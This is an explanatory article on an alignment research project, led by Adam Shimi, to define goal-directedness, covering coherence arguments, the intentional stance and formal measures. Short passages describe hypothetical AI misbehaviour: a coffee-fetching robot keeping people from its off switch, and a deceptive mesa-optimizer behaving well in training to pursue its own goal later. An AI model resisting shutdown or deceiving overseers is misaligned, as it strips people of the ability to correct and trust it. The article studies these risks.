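# Adam Shimi and collaborators on defining goal-directedness

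## Why the project looked for a definition of goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is the property of trying to accomplish a goal. Many arguments about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest on predicting what a system with a goal would do, so it matters which systems are goal-directed. Between 2020 and 2022, a small group of researchers around Adam Shimi tried to clarify the concept. Their central text is a literature review by Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, published in January 2021, which ends with five tests for any proposed definition. The group published on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites for discussing alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend.

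### An argument that needs a goal

The group took its question from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who published four posts on goals in December 2018 and January 2019. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) sets out what he calls the Misspecified Goal argument. According to this argument, very intelligent systems will be able to plan long-term to achieve their goals. If the goal is even slightly wrong, the plans that serve it best will conflict with what people want, and the system will work against them. The usual example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to keep people away from its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee once it is switched off.

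Shah accepted this argument for systems that have goals, but he doubted that an intelligent system must have one. If it does not have to, engineers might avoid the problem by building capable systems without goals.

Answering that requires knowing which systems count as goal-directed. Shah compared two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses. The searching program then still plays perfectly, while the other keeps making the old moves and loses to almost anyone. Shah suggested that a system is goal-directed if one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve a particular goal. But "do whatever this table lists" must not count as a goal, or the table program would be goal-directed too, and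 Shah admitted that he had no theoretical way to decide which goals should count.

### Shah's triviality argument

One obvious definition was that a system is goal-directed if it maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which gives each state or history of the world a number for how much it is preferred. Coherence arguments seemed to show that any very intelligent system would do this. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can offer it three swaps that leave it with what it started with and three pennies fewer. An agent whose choices fit a single utility function is safe from such losses. A superintelligent system would presumably have no weaknesses of this kind that humans could spot, so it should look to them like a maximizer of expected utility. Many researchers thought such maximizers were dangerous.

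Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied that every system looks like a utility maximizer. For example, a robot that only twitches left or right at random can produce eight possible sequences in three steps. If it produces left, right, right, it has achieved the maximum utility under a function over histories that gives 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven. A function of the same kind would fit any other sequence equally well.

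Shah's own version covers a whole policy, the rule by which a system picks its actions from what it has observed. For a history *h* and a next action *a*:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The system collects 1 at every step, and a system that acts differently collects less, so the policy maximizes U. (If an episode can end early, U has to stay at 0 after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise a system might gain by departing once to keep the episode going.) This works for any policy. Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a table filled in at random.

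Fernandez (2019) summarizes the reasoning in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system is not goal-directed merely because its behaviour maximizes some utility function.

This is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the result behind many coherence arguments. By that theorem, anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility. Most of the axioms concern gambles, but an observer of a deterministic world sees no gambles, only one history happening in place of others. The remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive (whoever ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C), and one can always meet it by ranking the history that happened highest. The axioms constrain behavior more if utility may depend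 only on the state of the world at a given moment, but Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences would take that form.

Shah answered the objection that a twitching robot is not intelligent by saying that a system might contain an excellent model of the world, including how to change it, while its actions ignore that model. He fully agreed with a second objection, that nobody would build such a system, but said this was a different, empirical argument about what people build, which he addressed in a separate post.

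The point matters for the risk argument because "slightly wrong" is as loose a term as "utility function". A function that gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe is slightly wrong, but it leads to no catastrophe. The dangerous functions are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences match reality, and they are a small and special part of the whole set. Convergent subgoals are aims, such as self-preservation or gaining resources, that help with almost any final goal. Appealing to them doesn't avoid the problem, because Steve Omohundro's well-known derivation of them starts by defining an AI as a system that has goals.

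### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thought readers were drawing too strong a conclusion from this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, grants that any behaviour could be coherent. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home is back where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her if she wanted the trip. Grace argued, however, that Shah's reasoning concerns logical implication, while people want to know how probable various behaviours are in future AI. Pressure towards coherence could make some behaviours much more likely without ruling any out.

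She also distinguished looking coherent from being coherent. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits a system's behaviour, even when the preferences producing that behaviour conflict. For example, two couples may each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second is likely to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement.

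Grace's more realistic case is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. The program probably wants the user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, though it may have wanted exactly this sequence. If it is inconsistent, both the program and its makers have a reason to make its choices more consistent, and competition from more consistent systems would add to the pressure.

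Grace guessed that the changes would leave a system resembling its old self, with fewer conflicts. A creature that doesn't care whether it gives ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one, or any number in between, is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one exact series of trades. Consistent systems also waste less effort undoing their own work, so they move the world further in whatever direction they favour. That makes them more goal-directed in Shah's intuitive sense.

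Grace did not conclude that advanced AI will have goals. Nobody knows how strong the pressure towards goal-directedness is, and it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent. Shah replied that he had been attacking an earlier step, the inference from "intelligent" to "has goals at all", and that the pressure Grace described acts on systems that already have goals to some degree. The two largely agreed on that division. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) takes the same position, that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness but creates some pressure towards it in systems that already have a little.

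This leaves the original gap open, and Grace's reply needs a concept nobody had supplied. In a footnote, Grace says it is unclear when something inside a system should count as a preference. She suggests it may depend on whether that thing tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This is nearly the same question as what makes a system goal-directed. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pressed her on this point, arguing that before debating whether AI systems will become coherent maximizers, one needs to explain what it would mean for a real system to be one.

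### Goals as a way of predicting

Fernandez thought Shah's argument sound but incomplete. On this view, utility maximization can always explain a behaviour, so the question is whether it is the best explanation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had worked out a similar idea decades earlier in *The Intentional Stance*. Dennett describes three ways of predicting a system, which can be illustrated with a chess computer. Someone who takes the physical stance follows the currents through the circuits. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the electronics and relies on how the parts are meant to work, such as a routine that lists the legal moves and another that scores positions. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and has beliefs about the board, and so expects it to take an undefended queen.

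Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats as well as people, so almost anything can be described in terms of beliefs and desires. The description is justified if it predicts behavior more accurately, or with less work, than the other two stances. The triviality argument is a weak objection to this approach because the twitching robot's utility function is as long as the record of its twitches, and nobody could have written it down before the robot moved.

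However, if having a goal means that an observer predicts a system best by assuming one, then whether the system has a goal seems to depend on what the observer knows. Shah had already worried about this. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods and stopped when they had better explanations, and a program that solves a hard problem tends to seem less intelligent once somebody explains how it works. People might assume a system pursues a goal only because they have no other model of it. A forecast of catastrophe that rests on such ignorance is weak, but the forecast deserves to be taken seriously if assuming a goal predicts the system's behaviour in new situations with high accuracy.

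### Deconfusion, and the people who attempted it

Shimi's group called its task deconfusion, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the theory of AI alignment. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explains it as reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in the same way. At twenty he was no better a mathematician than they had been, but he was no longer confused because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. Soares thought people were still confused about "optimization" and "aiming", and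 said he would have to be careful to avoid nonsense if asked what they meant.

Shimi said that deconfusion could succeed without a full formalization, as long as it let people discuss goal-directedness coherently.

*Toying With Goal-Directedness* lists Shimi, Collman, Campolo and Sabrina Tang as members of the project. It describes two aims, to formalize the intuitions behind goal-directedness and to establish its relevance to AI safety. The collection was for unpolished posts, each giving its author's own ideas rather than an agreed view. Morgan Rogers took up the subject in 2022. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page lists all the posts below with their dates, except the one from November 2020.

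| Date | Author | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2020 | Shimi | *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* |
| 3 June 2020 | Shimi | *Focus: you are allowed to be bad at accomplishing your goals* |
| 8 June 2020 | Shimi | *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural* |
| 2 July 2020 | Campolo | *Goals and short descriptions* |
| 9 November 2020 | Shimi | *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* |
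| 18 January 2021 | Shimi, Campolo, Collman | *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* |
| 19 January 2021 | Shimi | *Against the Backward Approach to Goal-Directedness* |
| 11 March 2021 | Shimi | *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* |
| 9 August 2021 | Shimi | *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* |
| 8 January 2022 | Rogers | *Goal-directedness: my baseline beliefs* |
| 18 August 2022 | Rogers | *Goal-directedness: relativising complexity* |

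The first of the two January 2021 posts is a review that starts from intuitions about goal-directedness, and the second defends that method. The March post tries to quantify those intuitions.

### What a clearer concept was supposed to do

In the November 2020 post, Shimi claimed that every approach to alignment he knew of would benefit from a clearer idea of goal-directedness. One of his examples was inner alignment. Training searches for a model that scores well on an objective, and it may find a model that runs its own search, guided by its own objective. Researchers call such a model a mesa-optimizer. Work on inner alignment asks when mesa-optimizers appear and how closely their objectives match the one used in training. Critics had complained that the theory depends on an objective written out somewhere inside the model, which real systems may well lack. An account of what goal-directed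 systems have in common would let researchers check whether the same warnings apply to a trained model that pursues a goal without an explicit search. If they do, the field might study such models more widely. If not, it would have better reason to concentrate on internal search.

Shimi's case for myopia starts from deception. A mesa-optimizer might behave well during training in order to pursue its own objective later, and an overseer would find that hard to detect. A deceptive system has to plan ahead, so some researchers hoped to look for myopia, or making only short-term plans, because they thought it would be easier to recognize than honesty. Myopia, like goal-directedness, had no settled definition. Several writers treat long-term goals as part of goal-directedness, so Shimi expected work on one concept to help with the other.

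He also pointed to DeepMind's research on incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent with a given goal would benefit from observing or controlling. That research represents the goal as a utility function, so it inherits the problem Shah had identified, that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. A narrower account of goals could make its results more relevant to systems that actually pursue them. In each of these cases, Shimi showed where a better concept would fit into existing work, but whether it would change any conclusions could not be known until someone found it.

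## The five tests, and how four definitions score on them

Shimi, Campolo and Collman searched philosophy, neuroscience and alignment research for recurring intuitions about goals, and turned them into five tests for any proposed definition of goal-directedness. They assumed only that goal-directedness has levels and that some of these can be compared, not that it is a yes-or-no property or a single scale.

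### What each test requires

A definition has to restrict what can count as a goal. In the review's words, "goals cannot just be the set of all utility functions", because Shah had shown that any behaviour fits some utility function. The definition should count "win this game of chess" as a goal but exclude "play exactly these forty moves". The review collects several proposed restrictions. Fernandez favoured simple functions. Hoagy, another LessWrong writer, proposed admitting only functions whose expected value the system can systematically change through its actions, since a system that scores the maximum whatever it does has nothing to pursue. Richard Ngo dropped utility functions and described goals in terms of the system's own concepts. Applying Ngo's version requires finding those concepts inside the system, a problem the three authors considered far from solved in 2021.

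The test of explainability comes mainly from Dennett. A definition should provide a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the more accurate or easier this explanation should be compared with a mechanical one. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly defined goal-oriented behaviour as "Behavior more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". When a footballer scores, Newton's laws are the shortest explanation of the ball's flight, but the shortest explanation of the player's movements is that she wants her team to score.

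A more goal-directed system should also generalize better, meaning that it adapts its behaviour when its environment changes. Shah suggested this in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, and psychologists have made a similar distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour for more than fifty years. Habits are automatic and take little effort but are inflexible, while goal-directed control takes deliberation and can adjust. A commuter driving by habit turns into the road that closed yesterday, while one who is thinking about getting to the office takes another route. Shimi and his collaborators found nobody who denied this link, at least for systems with some competence. Adapting well does not make a system safe, though, because a mesa-optimizer may adapt in pursuit of an objective its makers never intended.

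Far-sightedness means that the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be. This test comes almost entirely from alignment research. Neuroscientists and Dennett would call a system goal-directed even if it looked only one step ahead. Alignment researchers care about long horizons because the dangers they study, such as deception and the pursuit of resources, require planning ahead. So Shah's list of designs without goals includes agents that serve only a supervisor's short-term preferences.

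The last test concerns competence, which the review splits into ideal accomplishment and efficiency. Ideal accomplishment is how far a system can achieve its goal across many situations, and efficiency is how quickly or directly it moves towards the goal. In chess, ideal accomplishment would be the ability to beat a wide range of opponents, and efficiency would be the ability to win in few moves. According to the test, goal-directedness requires only a minimum of ideal accomplishment, but efficiency should increase with goal-directedness. A weak chess player wants to win as much as a strong one but has worse beliefs about the board. Below some level, however, an observer could no longer tell what the player was trying to do. This has some support from Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who inferred goals from the behaviour of planners with limited rationality, at least when choosing among a few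 candidate goals.

The efficiency half of the test is more doubtful. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which ranks its possible actions by a utility function and picks at random from, say, the top 1 per cent. The hope is that such a system, told to make paper clips, would run a successful factory without trying to turn the universe into paper clips. It would still accomplish its goal, though less efficiently than a maximizer. If that works, it is not obvious that the quantilizer is less directed at the goal. Efficiency may matter more to how dangerous a goal-directed system is than to whether a system is goal-directed.

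The group did not endorse all five tests. Shah's draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of new research, described them as properties that "should be true" of a goal-directed system. Shimi replied that the group had extracted the tests from the literature, without calling them fundamental, to force anyone proposing a definition to discuss them. Shah then changed the wording. According to the review, a definition may go against one of these intuitions, but it then needs a solid basis in most of the others.

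### Why optimization and agency are not the same thing

Goal-directedness needs its own tests because equating it with optimization, or making one concept part of the other, means rejecting half of the literature. Optimization often means internal search, in which a system compares possibilities and takes the one that scores best. Structural definitions, which depend on what happens inside the system, usually assume such a search. Dennett's definition does not, because he counts a thermostat as an intentional system, and a thermostat doesn't search. Shah made a similar point about people, many of whom are goal-directed although no goal is "baked into the brain".

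Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, defined optimization as a process that reliably pushes the world into a small set of target states. This is too strict in one respect, because it excludes a bad chess player, who has a goal but keeps missing it. It is also too broad, because it includes a growing tree, which is unlikely to pass all five tests.

Agency overlaps more with goal-directedness, and Ngo uses the words interchangeably. In other fields, agency has extra conditions. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings and act by its own norms, which includes a minimal proto-organism but excludes a program that optimizes a function fixed from outside. The review kept goal-directedness because it is the more tractable concept.

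### The scores

The review applies the tests to four definitions. For the formal version of the intentional stance, it mainly discusses the change in what counts as a goal, so the table reuses the other scores from Dennett's original version.

| Definition | Goals | Explainability | Generalization | Far-sightedness | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett's intentional stance | Weak: relies on the everyday idea of a desire | Strong | Good | Not addressed | Good |
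| Intentional stance as utility maximization | Good, if the function is simple | Strong | Good | Not addressed | Good |
| Ngo's six traits | Promising but hard to assess | Good | Good, given competence | Required | Good |
| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | A utility function and a prior | Clear only in the perfect case | Good, for a fixed goal | Not addressed | Strong |

The intentional stance does well partly because Dennett's book makes up much of the literature that supplied the tests. Its main weakness is that "better explained" has no exact meaning. Dennett doesn't specify how to weigh accuracy against effort, or how many wrong predictions should rule out an explanation. This matters because people adopt the stance readily. ELIZA, an early chatbot, picked out keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions, yet people became emotionally attached to it.

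### Making the intentional stance exact

Fernandez's proposal in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* closes part of this gap. Under it, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximizer of expected utility. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over can predict a robot that only twitches. A program that models the whole world, works out the effects of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot is not goal-directed. Program length depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes the difference in length between two programs by at most a constant.

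Fernandez also offered a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you predict it best by treating it as a maximizer. Shah's worry about the observer's ignorance applies here. Many of his relatives predict their laptops best by supposing that the laptops want something, but that is no reason to fear that laptops will take over the world. The version about the shortest program largely avoids this problem, because it does not depend on what an observer knows about computers.

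Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already turned the comparison into a calculation. A "device" in their sense is a rule that maps what the system has seen and done so far to its next action. An "agent" is a system described by a goal, which usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes slips. They start with even odds between the two descriptions. Each then gains or loses credit according to how probable it made the observed behaviour:

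P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

Here *M*<sub>agent</sub> is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and *M*<sub>device</sub> is the same average over devices.

They tested this on a triangle that they steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows more than 10<sup>14</sup> fixed rules. There were only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

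| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Changing target on the way, if agents may switch goals | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
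| The same path, if agents may not switch | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

On the straight path, the agent description made the behaviour over 900 times as probable as the device description did. The slow route to the blue balloon supports the test on competence. The triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon was so hard to reach that no simple reaction rule predicted the path as well as the agent description did.

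Two of the results are weaker than they look. Guessing blindly among four moves would score about 138.6 on the random path, which beats both descriptions, so the 92 per cent means only that the device explained the path better than the alternative, though both explained it badly. For the wall path, Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that the behaviour seems to lose its agency once a simple rule describes it. Avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so they never compared that goal with the rule. The answer depends on which goals the experimenter allows, which is the problem behind the test on goals.

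They also considered a general version that includes every computable device and gives shorter descriptions a higher starting weight. In this version, a device can contain a program that works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that program. The goal-based description can then be favored only by a limited margin. Penalizing devices for computing time removes the limit but may make everything look like an agent, because agents' planning is not penalized. To counter this, they suggest doubling the penalty on the length of the goal, but they do not derive that figure. The review therefore treats the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

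In their informal examples, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays at a high level even without search. Listing its weights takes far more space than saying "it wants to win at Go", so by this standard a purely reactive system can be strongly goal-directed.

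*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) names *Agents and Devices* as its closest predecessor and extends the question to arbitrary variables in a causal model. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions of such behavioural measures and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues had already called their probability subjective and built the observer's background knowledge into it.

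### Ngo's six traits

Ngo thought that watching behaviour was not enough. A system may try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it, and to work out what such a system wants one has to look at how it thinks. He therefore described goal-directedness as a combination of six abilities, each a matter of degree:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and affects it
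- planning, or considering many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism, or choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence, or being united behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility, or changing the plan when circumstances change

A calculator probably has none of these. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, since it sends drivers around traffic jams. A question-answering system might be very intelligent and still lack planning or consequentialism.

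Ngo's definition is the only one of the four that explicitly requires far-sightedness, which it lists as "scale". It sets no minimum for ideal accomplishment, because the goal does not have to show in behaviour, and efficiency should follow from planning, consequentialism and flexibility together. Shimi and his collaborators object that the definition concerns how goal-directedness arises more than what follows from it, so it helps less in predicting a system's behaviour than Dennett's does. Ngo answered that there were no AGIs (systems with general, human-level intelligence) to observe, and that a deceptive one would behave well while people were watching. The reviewers also found no other source that made self-awareness a condition, and left it out of their tests.

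### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, gave the only completely formal definition of the four. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some utility function *U* and some prior ζ for which the following holds, whatever other policy π′ one tries:

if E(π′) ≥ E(π), then *K*(π′) ≥ *D*(ζ₀‖ζ) + *K*(*U*) + *g*

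The prior ζ is the system's starting beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, and E(π) is π's expected utility under those beliefs. *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable world and more to those with short programs. *D*(ζ₀‖ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀ and so penalizes peculiar beliefs. In words, any policy that does at least as well as π must be at least *g* bits longer than the goal, which includes both the utility function and the beliefs.

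If the prior takes 10 bits, the utility function takes 30, and the simplest policy that does as well as π takes 100, then *g* is 100 − 10 − 30 = 60. The twitching robot's *g* is far lower, because the utility function that fits the robot is about as long as the robot's own program, and subtracting that length leaves nothing.

The formula seems to have a flaw, because "the best policy for *U* and ζ" is itself a short description, which suggests that no policy could be much longer than its goal. Kosoy at first concluded that length alone would not work and that the formula also had to penalize computing time and memory. She then noticed that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so the short description need not correspond to any program that could run. This removes the flaw but makes the formula less realistic, because a policy with infinite *g*, which Kosoy calls perfectly goal-directed,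 has to be uncomputable too. In the comments on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, a reader worried that a policy might strongly optimize a non-trivial utility function and still score low on her later measure of agency. Kosoy agreed that this was important, and said she expected the version that ignores computing resources "to only be a toy model".

The definition does best on efficiency, for which Kosoy gave a short proof. Take two policies π₁ and π₂ with the same goal, and let *C* be the complexity of that goal in bits. Suppose π₁ scores higher, so that *g*₁ > *g*₂.

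1. Any policy that does at least as well as π₁ needs at least *C* + *g*₁ bits.
2. Since π₂ does not reach the score *g*₁, some policy π does at least as well as π₂ with fewer than *C* + *g*₁ bits.
3. By step 1, this π is too short to do as well as π₁.
4. So π₂ does no better than π, which does worse than π₁.

Higher *g* therefore means higher expected utility. The proof covers only policies judged by the same goal, while the definition requires only that some suitable goal exist. Kosoy conjectured that a high enough *g* would more or less determine a policy's goal. She later thought her formal statement of this was false, but that another version might work.

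Explainability is less certain. If *g* is infinite, the policy is optimal, and an observer can predict that it will do as well as possible. A finite *g* sets only a lower limit on the length of the policy. In the example above, π might be 100 bits long or 10,000, as long as no policy shorter than 100 bits performs as well. In the longer case, most of the system's behavior could be quirks that its goal doesn't explain.

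### The verdict, and the missing test

Shimi and his two collaborators judge the intentional stance, in its utility-maximizing form, and Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence to be the two most promising definitions. The first already had experimental support, though only in toy worlds. Kosoy's was stated exactly and came with a proof, but the three authors thought it was so compressed that it needed more study before anyone could judge it fully.

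Neither definition, as the review presents it, addresses far-sightedness. A program whose only goal is to win the next point of a game could pass as a utility maximizer. It could also earn a high *g*, since Kosoy's utility functions add up rewards over time, discounting later ones, and her formula allows a steep discount. Shah thought that the intentional stance "could easily be extended" to cover far-sightedness, and in his summary he credits the utility-maximizing form with passing all five tests. The extension might be as simple as admitting only goals with long horizons. But the reason for that condition would come from the arguments about AI risk, not from Dennett's account of prediction or Kosoy's account of complexity.

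## Turning the tests into numbers

Two months after the review, Shimi tried to express its tests as formulas. He started from an idea in *Focus* (June 2020), where he had objected to judging a system's goals by whether it achieves them. AlphaGo, for example, consistently loses to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it is still trying to win.

He therefore proposed comparing a system's policy with the policies a program produces while learning to reach a goal, rather than with policies that already reach it. If the goal is the set of positions in which a game is won, the program receives a reward of 1 for being in one of those positions and 0 otherwise. The comparison includes every policy that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) produces along the way, even the clumsy early ones. The closer the system's policy is to this collection of policies, the greater its focus on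 the goal.

The proposal had several problems. Shimi pointed out that a training run could begin with any policy and stop at once, so without a minimum amount of training every policy would belong to the collection. He suggested training until the learner had updated its estimate for every state, but a commenter objected that a program that had visited every position in Go would no longer be a beginner. The same commenter pointed out that a system that only fetches bananas would count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess", since fetching bananas satisfies that goal too. The commenter suggested defining a goal across many environments, including one with no bananas and a chess position one move from checkmate, where a system focused on the whole goal would play the winning move.

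### The focus of a goal

Shimi's post of March 2021 takes up that suggestion. It assumes a finite set of environments, each with finitely many states and no randomness. The system is a program π that receives observations and returns actions, and a goal *g* specifies which states to reach in each environment. Shimi assumed he knew what π would do from every starting state, and he allowed questions about this that no computer could answer. He wanted to settle what to look for in a system's behaviour before considering how to find it.

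Every goal must satisfy *K*(*g*) < *K*(π), which means that the shortest program for the goal must be shorter than the shortest program for the policy. This is Shimi's answer to the triviality argument, which says that any policy can be given a goal it always reaches, defined by running the policy in each environment and listing the states where it ends up. The condition excludes such a goal because its program has to contain the policy. If the policy takes 100 bits, the goal takes 100 bits plus a few more for the instruction to run it. "Reach the top right corner" might take 20 bits, so it is allowed.

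Each permitted goal gets four numbers between 0 and 1, which together make up its focus. Three of them, generalization, efficiency and explainability, correspond to tests in the review. Shimi left out far-sightedness, so none of the numbers measures how far ahead a system plans. The fourth number, the complexity factor 1 − 1/*K*(*g*), rises as the goal gets longer and mainly helps to compare goals that score alike on the other three.

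Generalization is the share of starting states from which π reaches the goal, minus a correction for triviality. The share counts only starting states from which the goal is reachable. Shimi averages the difference over the environments and replaces a negative result with 0. Triviality is 1 divided by the number of steps needed for random moves to have a chosen probability of being in a goal state. If every state is a goal state, one step is enough, so triviality is 1 and generalization is 0. Shimi did not know how to choose the probability.

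Efficiency is the number of steps an optimal policy needs, divided by the number π takes. Shimi averages this ratio over the starting states from which π succeeds, and then over the environments in which it succeeds at least once.

Suppose there are two environments, each with four starting states outside the goal:

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from which π reaches the goal | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
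| Steps that random moves need | 20 | 10 |
| Triviality | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of successes minus triviality | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Optimal steps divided by actual steps | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average of those ratios | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Generalization is (0.95 + 0.40)/2 = 0.675, and efficiency is (0.75 + 0.50)/2 = 0.625. The two failures in environment B do not lower efficiency, because the formula excludes failures. A system that reached the goal once by the shortest route and failed everywhere else would have an efficiency of 1, so efficiency means little unless generalization is reported with it.

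For explainability, Shimi trains a second policy on the goal, with a reward of −1 for every step outside it and 0 on arrival. This policy need not be optimal, but it must do several times better than random moves (he left open how many times). Its training gives each action a value, the total reward to expect after taking it. At each step, the error is

(value of the best action − value of the action π chose) / value of the best action

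A low average error means that the goal explains the behaviour well.

Shimi added a fifth number, which describes the system rather than any one goal. It is the share of π's actions that the best short mechanical model predicts exactly. Subtracting it from explainability gives a result between −1 and 1. A result near 1 means the goal is the better explanation, and a result near −1 means the mechanism is. This resembles the comparison in *Agents and Devices*, except that the two numbers being compared are on different scales. A goal-based prediction is penalized only slightly if the system takes the second-best action, but a mechanical prediction that misses a steering angle by five degrees counts as completely wrong. Shimi noticed this and suggested taking the similarity of actions into account in such cases.

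The result is a separate focus for each permitted goal rather than a single score. If one goal generalized about twice as well as any other, Shimi would treat it as the system's goal. Otherwise, the system would have no clear representative goal. He thought systems with a clear goal were more prone to the dangers Shah had described.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, first objected to the name. Shimi had called his numbers "sufficient statistics", a term for a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to some question. The number of heads in ten tosses is sufficient for estimating a coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information. To justify the term, Shimi had to argue that nothing else about a system could matter to its goal-directedness, and he had not tried to. Shimi granted this, but thought the claim useful as a working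 assumption.

Wentworth then turned to the formula for explainability. Adding the same constant to every value leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so it should represent the same goal, but it changes the error:

| Change to both values | Best action | Chosen action | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Add 90 | 100 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Subtract 18 | −8 | −10 | −0.25 |

Shimi fixed the reward, which prevents anyone from adding 90, but the reward he chose creates a worse problem. At −1 per step, an action that leads to the goal in eight steps is worth −8 and one that leads there in ten is worth −10, as in the last row of the table. The error is negative, and it falls further as the chosen action gets worse. If a low error means a good explanation, the goal would seem to better explain a system that wandered away from it. The ratio is also undefined if the best action is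 worth 0.

There is more than one easy way to repair the formula. Suppose a third action is worth 0. Dividing by the gap between the best and the worst action gives 2/10 = 0.2, and dividing by the gap between the best action and the average gives 2/4 = 0.5. Adding a constant to every value changes neither result, and nothing in the idea of explainability favours one formula over the other. Wentworth's broader complaint was that if several non-equivalent formulas seem equally plausible, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody yet understands the concept well enough to quantify it. He called Shimi's numbers proxies, like judging an AI's actions by how often a person presses an approval button. Such a proxy stops working once something optimizes for it.

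After a private conversation, Shimi agreed. He compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations and said that calling a formula "the solution" is misleading if the equations have several solutions. He then tried to argue for generalization, explainability and efficiency in a way that would leave only one possible formula.

### The wasp that seems to want the trap

Morgan Rogers faced a related problem in 2022, in a project that Shimi supervised. Rogers's sequence of posts, *Goal-directedness via explanations*, starts from the idea that behaviour is goal-directed if goals explain it better than other kinds of explanation do. A good explanation should be accurate and simple, and it should predict a lot.

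By these standards, a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water wants to be in the trap. The goal of getting sugar predicts its behaviour fairly well, but the goal of ending up in the trap predicts it better. For the same reason, a chess player who loses most games seems to be trying to lose. Shimi's generalization factor would have the same problem with any trap that catches most wasps.

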